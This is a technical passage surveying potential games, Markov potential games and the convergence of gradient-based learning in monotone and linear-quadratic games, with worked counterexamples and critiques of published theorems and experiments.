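In a potential game ∇ₖΦ = ∇ₖJₖ, so the first-order condition for maximising Φ with respect to player k's variables is also player k's own first-order condition, with the same multiplier μ for every player. A profile that maximises Φ is therefore a variational equilibrium, provided the constraints satisfy the regularity condition. A per-step constraint has a separate multiplier for each time step and random outcome, and all players share these multipliers.

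For example, suppose the two countries agree to catch at most 60% of the stock between them each season, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.6. Without this limit they would catch 71%, so the limit binds. The potential is largest at (0.3, 0.3), where each country's return would rise at a rate of 10/0.3 − 8.18/0.4 ≈ 12.9 if it could catch a larger fraction. The profile (0.25, 0.35) is also an in-class equilibrium, but its rates are about 19.5 and 8.1. Every split of the 60% in which neither country takes more than about 49% of the stock is an equilibrium. Solving the control problem selects the equilibrium where the two rates are equal.

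The earlier objection about units applies here too. Tripling country 1's rewards leaves its best replies unchanged, but the two mixed derivatives no longer match, so the game has no exact potential. Leonardos and colleagues define a weighted potential, in which the change in Φ is a fixed positive multiple of the deviating player's gain. With a weight of ⅓ for country 1, the original Φ is a weighted potential and still selects (0.3, 0.3), but country 1's price there is now three times country 2's. In Rosen's terms, this is a normalised equilibrium with weights ⅓ and 1.

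### A premise missing from the 2018 theorems

The conditions of both theorems cover only the rewards within a single step, not how actions change the state. Leonardos and colleagues show why this matters with a two-state game. Player A earns 2 in state 0, player B earns 2 in state 1, and each earns nothing in the other state. The state changes if the players' actions differ and otherwise stays the same. No action affects the current reward, so each state on its own is a potential game. But in state 0, A wants the actions to match and B wants them to differ, so the whole game has no deterministic equilibrium and no potential.

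A game with continuous states shows that the 2018 theorems do not exclude such conflicts. Let each player's policy be a constant action wₖ between 0 and 1. The rewards are r₁ = x₁ and r₂ = x₂, and the next states are

x₁ = a₁ and x₂ = a₂ − 2a₁.

All the second derivatives in the first theorem are zero, so its equalities hold. The conditions of the second theorem hold too, because r₁ = (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, and the remaining term −x₂ contains neither x₁ nor w₁. Both theorems therefore give the per-step potential x₁ + x₂. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out constants from the starting state, the returns and the supposed potential are

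J₁ = 9w₁, J₂ = 9(w₂ − 2w₁) and Φ = 9(w₂ − w₁).

Maximising this Φ gives w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. But player 1 would then gain 9 by switching to w₁ = 1, so the solution is not an equilibrium.

The missing premise is that a player cannot influence the states in its own remaining term. Here player 1's remaining term is −x₂, and player 1's action changes x₂. The proof wrongly treats equal second derivatives as equivalent to equal first derivatives. It requires every reward to have the same first derivatives in the state as φ, but those of r₁ are (1, 0) and those of φ are (1, 1).

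This game does have a potential, since the discounted sum of 3x₁ + x₂ is 9(w₁ + w₂). Other games meet the theorems' conditions but have no equilibrium in the class. Suppose the rewards and policies are the same, but the next states are x₁ = (a₁ − a₂)² and x₂ = −(a₁ − a₂)². Then x₁ + x₂ is zero after the first step, so every profile maximises its discounted sum. But player 1 wants the two constants to be far apart and player 2 wants them to be equal, so no profile is an equilibrium.

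The conditions are not necessary either. The radio game has a potential, but it fails the second equality of the first theorem because user 1's battery affects the two users' rewards differently. The "only if" half of the second theorem is also false. Suppose the state m records the last value of a₁a₂, and the rewards are r₁ = a₁a₂ and r₂ = −a₁a₂ + 2m/γ. After discounting, the delayed reward is twice what player 2 loses now, so both returns equal the discounted sum of a₁a₂, apart from a constant. That sum is a potential, although no split of the per-step rewards exists. Leonardos and colleagues give a finite example that also uses delayed rewards.

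### When one player's path does not affect the others

Later work includes a version of the missing premise in its conditions for a potential. Leonardos and colleagues assume that each state on its own is a potential game. They also assume either that actions do not affect transitions, or that a player cannot change the expected discounted sum of the part of its reward left after subtracting each state's potential.

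Many studies assume decoupled dynamics, which *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) defines as each agent's next state depending only on its own state and action. Yan and Liu (2025), in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this assumption to build potentials for driving tasks. An agent's reward may include a term that depends only on its own state and action, such as its speed. It may also include a term for each other agent, such as a penalty for being close, if both agents in the pair receive the same amount. The per-step potential adds up all the individual terms and counts each pair's shared term once.

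Decoupled dynamics do not guarantee a potential if the agents can react to one another's states. Suppose player 1's next state is its own action and player 1 earns x₁, while player 2 earns its own action a₂. Neither player's action affects the other's state. If player 1 always plays w₁ and player 2 plays w₂x₁, the parts of their returns that depend on w₁ are 9w₁ and 9w₁w₂. The mixed derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 0 and 9, but a potential requires them to be equal, so none exists. Yan and Liu's proofs assume that one agent's deviation leaves the other agents' paths unchanged, although the paper defines policies as functions of the whole state.

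*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) likewise states that, under decoupled dynamics, a game is a Markov potential game if its per-step rewards have a potential, even when policies depend on the whole state. The same example contradicts this. The paper's learning method avoids the problem because each player's policy depends only on that player's own observations and past actions.

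With continuous states, the split therefore gives a valid potential in these cases:

- All players have the same reward.
- The remaining terms depend only on the other players' parameters, as in the fishing game.
- Nobody can influence the states or actions in its own remaining term, either directly or through the others' reactions.

### The radio-power experiment

Valcarcel Macua and colleagues test their method on the game with four radio users. User k's battery level xₖ falls by δaₖ when it transmits at power aₖ, where δ is a random number between 0.7 and 1.3. The users' signals have base strengths of 2.019, 1.002, 0.514 and 0.308, and each is multiplied at every step by a random factor between 0.5 and 1. A user's reward is its data rate plus βxₖ, where β is the weight on battery charge. The per-step potential is

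φ = log(1 + h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + h₃a₃ + h₄a₄) + β(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

This potential is valid because each user's policy depends only on its own battery. If user 2 instead set its power equal to user 1's remaining charge, user 1 could lower user 2's next power from 1 to 0.5 by using half of a full charge of 1. With h₂ = 1 and no other users, the term −log(1 + h₂a₂) in user 1's reward would then rise by log(2/1.5) ≈ 0.29, but φ does not include this gain.

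The policy was a neural network with three hidden layers of 32 units that output the mean of a Gaussian. It was trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each training iteration used 4,000 simulated steps.

For comparison, they drew 100 random sequences of signal strengths and battery drain, each 100 steps long, and used them to compute two benchmarks with a convex solver:

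- Averaging the sequences gave a single problem without randomness, with an optimal value of 33.19.
- Solving each sequence separately and averaging the optimal values gave 34.90. This estimates an upper bound, because each solution uses knowledge of the future that no real policy has.

After 400 iterations, the trained policy reached 32.34, which is 97% of the first benchmark and 93% of the second.

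All three numbers are discounted sums of φ, not the users' returns, and a high potential does not mean the users do well. Leaving batteries aside, suppose two users each have a signal of strength 1. If both transmit at power 10, the potential is log 21 ≈ 3.04 and their data rates add up to 1.29. If only one transmits, the potential falls to log 11 ≈ 2.40, but the total data rate rises to 2.40.

The paper does not measure the best-response gap, but the potential gives a rough bound on it. Any gain a user made by deviating would raise Φ by the same amount from 32.34. No policy should be able to raise Φ above about 34.90, so no user can gain more than about 2.6, apart from sampling error. This bound also covers deviations to policies the network cannot represent. The paper doesn't report individual returns, so it is hard to judge how large 2.6 is for a single user.

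The bound also assumes that each user's power depended only on its own battery. The paper describes one network that maps the state to the actions, but it does not explain how the network kept one user's power from depending on another user's battery.

Each user in the experiment has its own power and battery limits, so the experiment does not test the method under shared limits. There is no shared price to compare, so the result provides no evidence about the equal-price property.

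### Convergence rates and general utilities

A control problem with neural-network policies may have many local maxima, and TRPO does not guarantee finding a global one. Leonardos and colleagues give stronger guarantees for games with finitely many states and actions, where each player adjusts its action probabilities in each state by projected gradient steps. Each player's gradient equals the gradient of Φ in that player's own parameters, so the simultaneous updates are gradient ascent on Φ, and small enough steps never lower it. Gradient domination, the property used earlier to prove existence, then implies that a profile where Φ has almost no upward slope is close to an equilibrium. The players reach an ε-equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from play.

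Barakat and colleagues extend these results to general-utility Markov games, where each player's utility is a concave function of the players' occupancy measures and need not be a sum of rewards. Such a utility can express goals that no fixed reward per visit can. If the goal is to visit states in prescribed proportions, for example, the value of a visit depends on how often the players already go there. In the potential version, a single function of all the occupancy measures tracks the gain of any player who deviates.

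The rates depend on what the players can observe. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Available information | Cost of reaching an average gap of ε | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 1/ε² iterations | 4 times the cost |
| A simulator that can start in any state | 1/ε⁴ samples | 16 times the cost |
| Only sampled play from the usual starting states | 1/ε⁵ samples | 32 times the cost |

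The gap is an average over the training iterations, so the gap for the final policies may be larger. The number of iterations grows with the sum of the players' action counts, not their product. Ten players with five actions each have 50 actions in total but almost 10 million joint actions. The constants can still be large if the players rarely visit some states. In general, the players must also send one another estimates of their occupancy measures, though this isn't necessary with ordinary rewards.

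The theorems do not cover continuous states, neural networks or shared limits. Barakat and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming a potential game is restrictive unless all players have the same utility.

### Games that are only approximately potential

*BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games* (2025) notes that most dynamic games are not Markov potential games. One response is to allow an error. In an α-potential game, some function Φ satisfies

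| [Jₖ(wₖ′, w₋ₖ) − Jₖ(wₖ, w₋ₖ)] − [Φ(wₖ′, w₋ₖ) − Φ(wₖ, w₋ₖ)] | ≤ α

for every deviation by a single player. If a profile brings Φ to within ε of its maximum, a deviation can raise Φ by at most ε and so can raise the player's return by at most α + ε. The profile is therefore an (α + ε)-equilibrium. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) states this result for both open-loop and closed-loop play.

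The guarantee is useful only if α is small. Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) report in *Markov Population Potential Game* that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is an α-potential game, but that α may be arbitrarily large. A constant Φ always works if α is the largest gain any player could make, but the guarantee then doesn't distinguish better profiles from worse ones. In the matching chase on the interval from 0 to 1, no function does better than a constant. In a cycle of four moves around the corners of the square, the deviating player gains 1 at each move, while any Φ must return to its starting value. At least one move therefore has an error of 1 or more, and 1 is also the largest possible gain.

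Games that are almost team games have a small α. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) lists these perturbed team games as a standard example. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most 0.01 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted differences sum to between −0.1 and 0.1. A player who changes policy can shift this sum by at most 0.2, so α is at most 0.2.

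The same calculation shows how much it matters when the missing premise fails. In the game used to test the 2018 theorems, let the next value of x₂ be a₂ − ca₁, so that c measures how strongly player 1 affects player 2's state. With Φ as the discounted sum of x₁ + x₂, the error is at most 9c. For c = 0.1, the guaranteed bound on the gap is 0.9, but maximising Φ gives w₁ = w₂ = 1, which is an exact equilibrium. For c = 2, the bound is 18 and the actual gap is 9.

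Jordan and Kamgarpour derive an explicit α for games in which players see only noisy observations of their own states. Each player reacts to its last m observations and the actions between them. Under a stability condition, older information loses importance at a rate ρ per step. If the fully observed game has a per-step potential, the approximate game has an α of at most 8H²(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹, where H is the number of steps. With H = 20, ρ = ½ and m = 15, this bound is about 0.2, compared with returns that range from 0 to 20. A longer memory reduces the error but requires many more samples, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with m.

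Liu and colleagues study traffic with so many travellers that no individual affects the total. They give conditions on rewards and transitions under which maximising one function yields an equilibrium. The condition on rewards often holds in transport, but the one on transitions generally does not. If only the condition on rewards holds, the KKT conditions guarantee only that the values of any two actions used in the same state differ by at most ε. This is weaker than equilibrium because an unused action could still be better by more than ε.

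## When gradient learning reaches an equilibrium and when it does not

In a potential game, small enough gradient steps never lower the potential, so gradient play cannot cycle, but in other games the players may never settle. To predict where gradient play goes, we need to ask separately whether a parameter profile is a rest point, whether it is an equilibrium, and whether players who start close enough converge to it.

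### Rest points, equilibria and attraction

Suppose player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses y, and they minimise the costs

f₁ = x²/2 + 2xy and f₂ = y²/2 + 2xy.

If y = 0, player 1's cost is x²/2, which is smallest at x = 0. The same holds for player 2, so the origin is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because the best-reply lines x = −2y and y = −2x intersect only there.

The pseudo-gradient, which stacks each player's slope in its own choice, is F = (x + 2y, 2x + y). A gradient step of size η subtracts ηF from (x, y). On the line x = y, F = 3(x, y), so a step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance to the origin by 0.7. On the line x = −y, F = −(x, y), so the same step multiplies the distance by 1.1. Any other starting point is the sum of a point on each line. From (0.02, 0), the part on x = y shrinks towards zero while the part on x = −y grows, and after 48 steps the players are close to (1,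 −1) and still moving outwards.

The numbers 3 and −1 are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F, which here has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). If all the eigenvalues at a rest point have positive real parts, players who start nearby and take small steps converge to it. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, players move away from the point from almost every nearby starting position. A rest point is a saddle if some of its eigenvalues have positive real parts and others have negative ones.

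Now suppose x and y must stay between −1 and 1, and a projection enforces this after each step. At y = −1, player 1's cost is x²/2 − 2x, which is lowest at x = 1. Player 2 likewise prefers y = −1 when x = 1, so (1, −1) is an equilibrium. By symmetry, so is (−1, 1). Neither point would be an equilibrium without the limits. Gradient play with small steps converges to one of these corners from every start with x ≠ y, and to the origin only from the line x = y.

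Leaving the origin may help or hurt the players. Each has a cost of 0 at the origin and −1.5 at either corner. If we add 2y² to player 1's cost and 2x² to player 2's, neither player's gradient changes, because neither controls the variable added to their own cost. But each player's cost at the corners rises to 0.5, which is worse than at the origin.

This game has a potential, x²/2 + y²/2 + 2xy, which the players lower with every small step. The origin is an equilibrium but also a saddle point of the potential, so gradient play can fail to converge to it even in a potential game. The table also includes two single-player examples that show other ways in which some of the properties can hold without the others.

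| Rest point | Equilibrium? | Attracts nearby players? |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, for the return w(1 − w)² with w from 0 to 1 | No | No |
| w ≈ 0.96, for the cost (w² − 1)² + 0.3w | No, w ≈ −1.04 costs 0.60 less | Yes |
| The origin in the two-player game | Yes | No |
| (1, −1) in the same game with limits | Yes | Yes |

### Gradient domination: rest points are equilibria

Gradient domination rules out the first two rows of the table. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, state it for n players without limits on their parameters. For some μ > 0, every player i and every profile must satisfy

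(length of ∇ᵢfᵢ)² ≥ 2μ × (player i's cost − the lowest cost player i could reach by changing only its own parameters).

Under this condition, no player can lower its cost by changing only its own policy when all the gradients are zero, so every rest point is an equilibrium. The condition also gives an upper bound on the best-response gap, which can't be obtained by training an opponent. For example, if μ = 1 and every player's gradient has a norm of at most 0.1, no player can gain more than 0.005 by changing only its own policy.

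The two-player game without limits satisfies the gradient domination condition with μ = 1, since Player 1 can lower its objective by at most (x + 2y)²/2, which is half its squared slope. Gradient play still moves away from the equilibrium, so gradient domination implies that rest points are equilibria but not that players approach them.

The condition also allows several equilibria. One of Chao and Etesami's examples is a team game in which both players have the cost

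(x₁ − 1)²(x₂ + 1)² + (x₁ + 1)²(x₂ − 1)².

With x₂ fixed, this is a quadratic in x₁ with curvature of at least 4, so the condition holds. The equilibria are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the cost is 0, and the origin, where it is 2. The origin is a saddle point, and here the team can lower its cost by leaving it.

Chao and Etesami also give a method that converges to saddle equilibria. It is designed to reduce the total gap, which is the sum of what each player could save by deviating. In the first example, the total gap is (x + 2y)²/2 + (2x + y)²/2. Its gradient is (5x + 4y, 4x + 5y), whose Jacobian has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges to the origin from any starting point.

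The full method updates one randomly chosen player at a time. It first estimates every player's best reply with an inner loop of gradient steps. It then uses the chosen player's ordinary gradient if that would reduce the total gap fast enough, and adds a correction if not. In a version of the first example with small sine and cosine terms, the corrected method converged to the saddle equilibrium from the starting points shown, while plain updates failed. However, the correction uses the gradients of the other players' costs, which independent learners do not have.

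### Monotone games: every step brings the players closer

A stronger condition makes the equilibrium attract players from everywhere. A game is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0,

(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ μ × (distance between z and z′)²

for all profiles z and z′. Suppose also that F never changes by more than L times the distance between two profiles. If players take a gradient step from z, and z* is the equilibrium, then

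new squared distance to z* ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²) × old squared distance.

The factor is below 1 for any positive step size under 2μ/L². Projecting two points onto a convex set cannot increase the distance between them, so the argument also holds under convex constraints. If the players share the constraints and project jointly, z* is the variational equilibrium.

*Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (Bemporad and Tatarenko, 2026) gives a test for smooth costs. A game is strongly monotone if all the eigenvalues of the average of its Jacobian and the Jacobian's transpose are at least μ. The first example fails because its Jacobian is symmetric and has the eigenvalue −1. If player 2's cost is changed to y²/2 − 2xy, the Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1), the off-diagonal entries cancel in the average, and the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1. The players influence each other as strongly as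 before, but in opposite directions. Here L² = 5, so gradient play converges for every step size below 0.4. Each update with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 0.85, whereas a step size of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.25, so gradient play diverges.

Bemporad and Tatarenko show that every monotone game with convex quadratic costs has this structure. The game's pseudo-gradient is the gradient of one convex function plus a linear part in which the players' influences on each other cancel. They use this result to fit monotone games to data on costs or best replies. If the true game is not monotone, the fitted game is only an approximation, and at its equilibrium the real players may still be able to gain by changing their own actions.

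*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) uses strict monotonicity to prove that gradient play converges in a regularised coordination game. The limit is an ε-equilibrium of the original game. Having each player's cost be strictly convex in their own choice would not be enough in general, since the first example also has that property.

If μ = 0, plain gradient play may fail. In the zero-sum game with payoff xy, for example, it spirals outwards. The extra-gradient method fixes this by taking a trial step and then using the gradient at the trial point for the real step. With a step size of 0.1 in this game, the distance to equilibrium grows by 0.5% per plain step and shrinks by 0.5% per extra-gradient step. At the saddle in the first example, the extra-gradient method moves players away even faster than plain gradient play does.

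Chen and Li use a variant of this method for Markov games with continuous states and actions. Their algorithm adds a pull towards an anchor profile, strong enough to make the problem strongly monotone, solves that problem by extra-gradient steps, and then moves the anchor. They assume that some profile z* satisfies

F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z,

so that a small gradient step from z never leads away from z*, to first order. Such a z* must be an equilibrium, because a player who moves in a straight line towards its part of z*, while the others play theirs, never raises its cost.

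The algorithm may still end at a different rest point. In the table's first example, w = ⅓ meets the assumption, but players who start at w = 1 stay there. Chen and Li use gradient domination to rule out such points, but it fails in the game with two rooms. For policies like those in that game, their argument shows only that first-order gains vanish. Even where gradient domination holds, the guarantee covers a weighted average of the gaps during training, not the final policies.

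### Hidden monotone games

*Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each player i adjusts parameters θᵢ, a smooth map turns them into an action xᵢ, and the costs depend only on the actions. The game in x, called the hidden game, is monotone, but the game in θ usually is not.

Let Dᵢ be the matrix of slopes of player i's action in its parameters, and gᵢ the slope of its cost in its action. By the chain rule, the gradient in θᵢ is Dᵢᵀgᵢ. To first order, a plain gradient step therefore changes the action by −ηDᵢDᵢᵀgᵢ, which distorts the direction −gᵢ that would work in the monotone game. The corrected update is

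θᵢ ← θᵢ − η (DᵢᵀDᵢ)⁺ ∇ᵢfᵢ(θ),

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which ignores changes of the parameters that leave the action unchanged. With this update, the action changes by −ηgᵢ to first order, as if the players were playing the hidden game directly.

For example, let x be a sigmoid of θ, and let the player minimise (x − ½)²/2 with a step size of 0.1. At θ = 2, the action is 0.881. A plain step lowers it by 0.0004. The corrected step lowers it by 0.044, which is close to the 0.038 from a step taken directly in the action. At θ = 5, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, the corrected step overshoots and takes the action from 0.993 to 0.082.

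Sakos and colleagues prove three guarantees:

- If the hidden game is monotone, the expected error of the average action falls in proportion to log t/√t after t steps with noisy gradients. Finding parameters that produce this average action may be impractical.
- If it is strongly monotone, the expected squared distance between the current actions and the equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/t.
- If it is strongly monotone and the gradients are exact, the squared distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

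All three assume that the slopes in Dᵢ stay above a fixed positive bound for every parameter value, meaning the player can always move its action in any direction at a minimum rate. Because the parameters range over all real numbers, the player could then move its action in one direction without limit. The assumption therefore excludes every bounded action set, including probabilities and the outputs of the sigmoid that the paper gives as an example.

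A local version of the result holds for sigmoids. The sigmoid's slope is at least 0.09 while an action stays between 0.1 and 0.9. If players start close enough to an equilibrium well inside this range, small corrected steps with exact gradients move their actions closer to it, so the actions stay within the range.

Near such an equilibrium, plain gradient play also converges if the hidden game is strongly monotone, because the matrix DᵢDᵢᵀ is nearly constant there and measuring distances with its inverse removes the distortion. The correction is therefore most useful far from the equilibrium. In one experiment, each of 30 players chose the probability of visiting a crowded bar by adjusting five inputs to a fixed neural network. Over 100 random starts, the corrected method converged exponentially, while plain gradient descent did not reach the equilibrium. The players adjusted the network's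 inputs, not its weights, so the experiment does not test ordinary network training.

### Linear-quadratic games

Linear-quadratic games are a standard test for policy gradients because their equilibria can be computed independently of the learning method. The state z is a list of real numbers and follows the linear rule

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B₁u₁ + … + B_N u_N,

where uᵢ is player i's action. Player i pays zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ at every step, which penalises distance from zero and effort. Its policy is linear, uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and its parameters are the entries of the gain matrix Kᵢ. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, consider play without end, discounting or noise, in which only the starting state is random.

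The costs are not convex in the gains, and they are infinite if the gains fail to keep the state under control. Even so, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every rest point with finite costs is an equilibrium, provided that the starting states vary in every direction. When the others' gains are fixed, player i faces a standard single-agent problem, the linear-quadratic regulator. Its gradient is

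2(RᵢKᵢ − BᵢᵀPᵢM)S,

where M is the matrix that takes one state to the next under all the policies, Pᵢ gives player i's future cost from each state, and S records how far the state strays in each direction. S is invertible, so a zero gradient makes the bracket zero, and that is the condition for an optimal gain. Because a linear rule is optimal for this problem among all policies, the result is also an equilibrium over all policies.

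A game with one state variable shows that such an equilibrium can still repel learners. Left alone, the state triples at every step. Two players with gains k₁ and k₂ change the factor from 3 to m = 3 − k₁ − k₂, and each pays z² + uᵢ² per step. From a starting state of 1, player i's total cost is

fᵢ = (1 + kᵢ²)/(1 − m²), as long as m is between −1 and 1.

Setting both slopes to zero gives kᵢ(1 − m²) = m(1 + kᵢ²) for each player. Either the gains are equal or their product is 1, which leads to three equilibria.

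| Gains (k₁, k₂) | Costs | Eigenvalues of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| (1.298, 1.298) | 3.21 and 3.21 | 20.7 and −0.61 |
| (2.215, 0.451) | 6.65 and 1.35 | 21.6 and 0.92 |
| (0.451, 2.215) | 1.35 and 6.65 | 21.6 and 0.92 |

The equal equilibrium is a saddle. If player 1 starts with a slightly higher gain than player 2, player 2 lowers its gain, and player 1 then raises its own further. The players move to an equilibrium in which player 1 bears most of the cost, and their total cost rises from 6.42 to 8. If the uncontrolled state grew by a factor of less than 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 instead of 3, the equal equilibrium would attract learners.

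### How often gradient play avoids the equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game is a saddle, players who start at random near it almost surely do not converge to it, however small their steps. They then searched for such games with two state variables and two players, each with one action and therefore two gains. They used

B₁ = (1, 1), B₂ = (b, 1), Q₁ = diag(0.01, 1), Q₂ = diag(1, q), R₁ = 0.01 and R₂ = r,

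where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. For each setting of b, q and r, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game with a separate solver and checked the eigenvalues there.

The share of games with a saddle ranged from 0% to 25% across settings. It was highest, at about 250 of 1,000 games, when r ≈ 0.35, b = 0 and q = 0.01. The paper reports that when b = 0, at least 5% of games had a saddle for every tested value of q and r. But it also reports no saddles for q = 0.01 and r = 0.1 when b varied between −0.5 and 0.5. These two results conflict at b = 0, so the effect of b is unclear.

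In experiments with gradient play on two of the games with saddles, players who started within 0.25 of the equilibrium moved away and settled into a cycle around it. Averaging the policies over time did not recover the equilibrium. The first game had b = 0, q = 0.147, r = 0.01 and a matrix A with rows (0.588, 0.028) and (0.570, 0.056). The eigenvalues at its equilibrium were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With the experiment's step size of 0.05, a small deviation along the eigenvector for −0.21 grows by about 1% per step.

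The figure of up to 25% is therefore the share of games whose one computed equilibrium is a saddle, not the share in which cycles were observed. If a game has other equilibria, as the game with a tripling state does, gradient play may avoid the saddle and still converge to one of them. The proof does rule out a general guarantee that learners who start near an equilibrium will reach it. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the problem persists when players estimate their gradients from samples, because such methods follow the same path on average.

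Chao and Etesami show that linear-quadratic games satisfy their gradient domination condition if the gains are bounded and the starting states vary in every direction. Their corrected method can therefore aim for the saddles that gradient play avoids, but it again requires sharing cost information. Other positive results use methods closer to ordinary policy gradients but change one of the assumptions behind the negative result.

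### Zero-sum costs

Mazumdar and colleagues assume that both players are penalized for the state's distance from zero and for effort, so their games are never zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the players' influences on each other cancel in the averaged Jacobian, as in the example with opposite signs. This leaves only each player's curvature in its own feedback gain, which is positive at an equilibrium of a zero-sum linear-quadratic game under the usual assumptions. Such an equilibrium therefore cannot be a saddle of gradient play, and players who start close enough to it and take small enough steps converge to it.

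*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) presents three projected nested-gradient methods that converge from points farther from the equilibrium. They converge slowly at first and then at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. These methods run one player's learning inside the other's, so the result does not cover players who update at the same time.

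### Finite horizons, noise and regularised costs

Other results cover games that end after T steps, with a separate gain for each player at each step. The saddle in the game with a tripling state comes from using the same gain at every step. If that game ends with a final cost of z² to each player, solving it backwards gives equilibrium gains of 1 at the last step, 1.286 at the one before and 1.298 before that. These gains converge to the equal equilibrium that gradient play with a single gain avoids.

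Gradient play is also locally stable in this game when the players update all the separate gains at once. At the equilibrium, small changes in earlier gains do not affect the gradient at a later step, because that gradient is zero for every value of the state, so the stability of each step can be checked separately. At a step where the average of z² is s and the players' future costs are P₁z² and P₂z², the Jacobian of the players' gradients has eigenvalues 2s and 2s(1 + P₁ + P₂), which are both positive.

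Without noise, however, s shrinks quickly. Near the equal equilibrium, it falls by a factor of about 6 per step, so by the sixth step the gradient is about one ten-thousandth as sensitive to the gains as at the first. Noise at every step keeps s from vanishing. *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (uz Zaman, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hambly, Xu and Yang proved global linear convergence for such finite games under a condition on the noise. Hambly, Xu and Yang use a natural policy gradient, which corrects for how widely the state varies. Chao and Etesami describe the condition as requiring enough noise.

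Noise does not guarantee stability in every game, because it does not enter the equations for the equilibrium gains. With several state variables, even a single step can be a saddle. Suppose player 1 wants x + 2y to be zero, player 2 wants 2x + y to be zero, and there is no penalty on effort. The last step of this game is the first example in this section, and each player's action affects the other's target twice as much as its own. uz Zaman and colleagues cite a more general condition, diagonal dominance, which requires a player's effect on its own problem to outweigh the others' effects at each step. They note that enough noise alone may not ensure this.

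Their own method changes the costs so that diagonal dominance holds. It adds to each player's cost τ times the relative entropy between that player's policy and a standard normal distribution. All the equilibria then consist of Gaussian policies with linear means, and the penalty affects the gains as if τ/2 had been added to the cost of effort. In the first example, the penalty adds τx²/2 and τy²/2, which changes the eigenvalues from 3 and −1 to 3 + τ and τ − 1. Gradient play therefore converges to the origin if τ is above 1.

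The theorem requires

τ > 2β²P(N − 1),

where β is the size of the largest matrix Bᵢ and P the size of the largest future-cost matrix at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is then unique. To find it, the algorithm starts at the last step, lets all the players repeatedly switch to their best replies, and then moves back one step. With a slightly stricter bound, the number of rounds per step needed for an error of ε grows only with log(1/ε).

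These updates are best replies rather than gradient steps, so the penalty partly corrects overshooting. Suppose three players with an effort cost of 0.1u² each act once on the same single-variable state, and the final cost is z². If all three switch to their best replies, a shared error in their gains changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.8. With τ = 2, the error shrinks to 0.95 times its size, although the theorem would require τ > 4. Small gradient steps would converge here even without the penalty.

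The penalty also does not remove the saddle that comes from reusing one gain. In the infinite game with a tripling state, two equal gains k can control the state only if k is above 1, but the equilibrium with equal gains attracts gradient play only if (1 + τ/2)k² is below 1. No positive τ satisfies both conditions. This result therefore requires both the finite horizon and the backward order.

If τ is too small or zero in the original game, uz Zaman and colleagues increase it by δ and show that the result is an equilibrium of the original game up to an error proportional to δ. But δ must be large enough to satisfy the theorem's condition, so this error cannot be made arbitrarily small.

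### Separate states and nearly symmetric influence

Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, consider such contraction conditions restrictive because they scale badly with the number of players or the length of the game, so they remove the shared state. Each player controls only its own state, in continuous time up to a final time T, and its policy depends only on that state and the time. The players affect one another only through costs, for example costs that increase with the distance between their positions.

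Let qᵢⱼ be the weight on the product of the states of players i and j in player i's cost. If qᵢⱼ = qⱼᵢ for every pair, the game has an exact potential. Otherwise it is an α-potential game, with α proportional to

C = the largest value, over players i, of Σⱼ |qᵢⱼ − qⱼᵢ|.

The potential must also be convex in the states. This excludes cases like the first example, whose potential x²/2 + y²/2 + 2xy is symmetric between the players but has a saddle point. Convexity always holds if each player minimizes a weighted sum of its squared distances from the others, with nonnegative weights.

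Each policy has a slope, which determines how strongly the player corrects random deviations of its state from the mean, and an intercept, which steers the mean. Each player's cost splits into one term for the slopes and another for the intercepts. The slope term satisfies gradient domination, and the intercept term of the potential is strongly convex, so gradient learning cannot get stuck at a suboptimal stationary point in either part.

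With symmetric weights, independent policy gradients therefore converge to an equilibrium at a linear rate from any bounded starting slopes. Suppose two players have distance weights of 1, the game lasts for T = 1, and the final cost has weight 1. The theorem then allows any step size below 1/6 for the intercepts. At a step size of 0.1, the bound on the intercepts' squared error falls by 20% per update, which reduces it by a factor of 1,000 in 31 updates. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of players.

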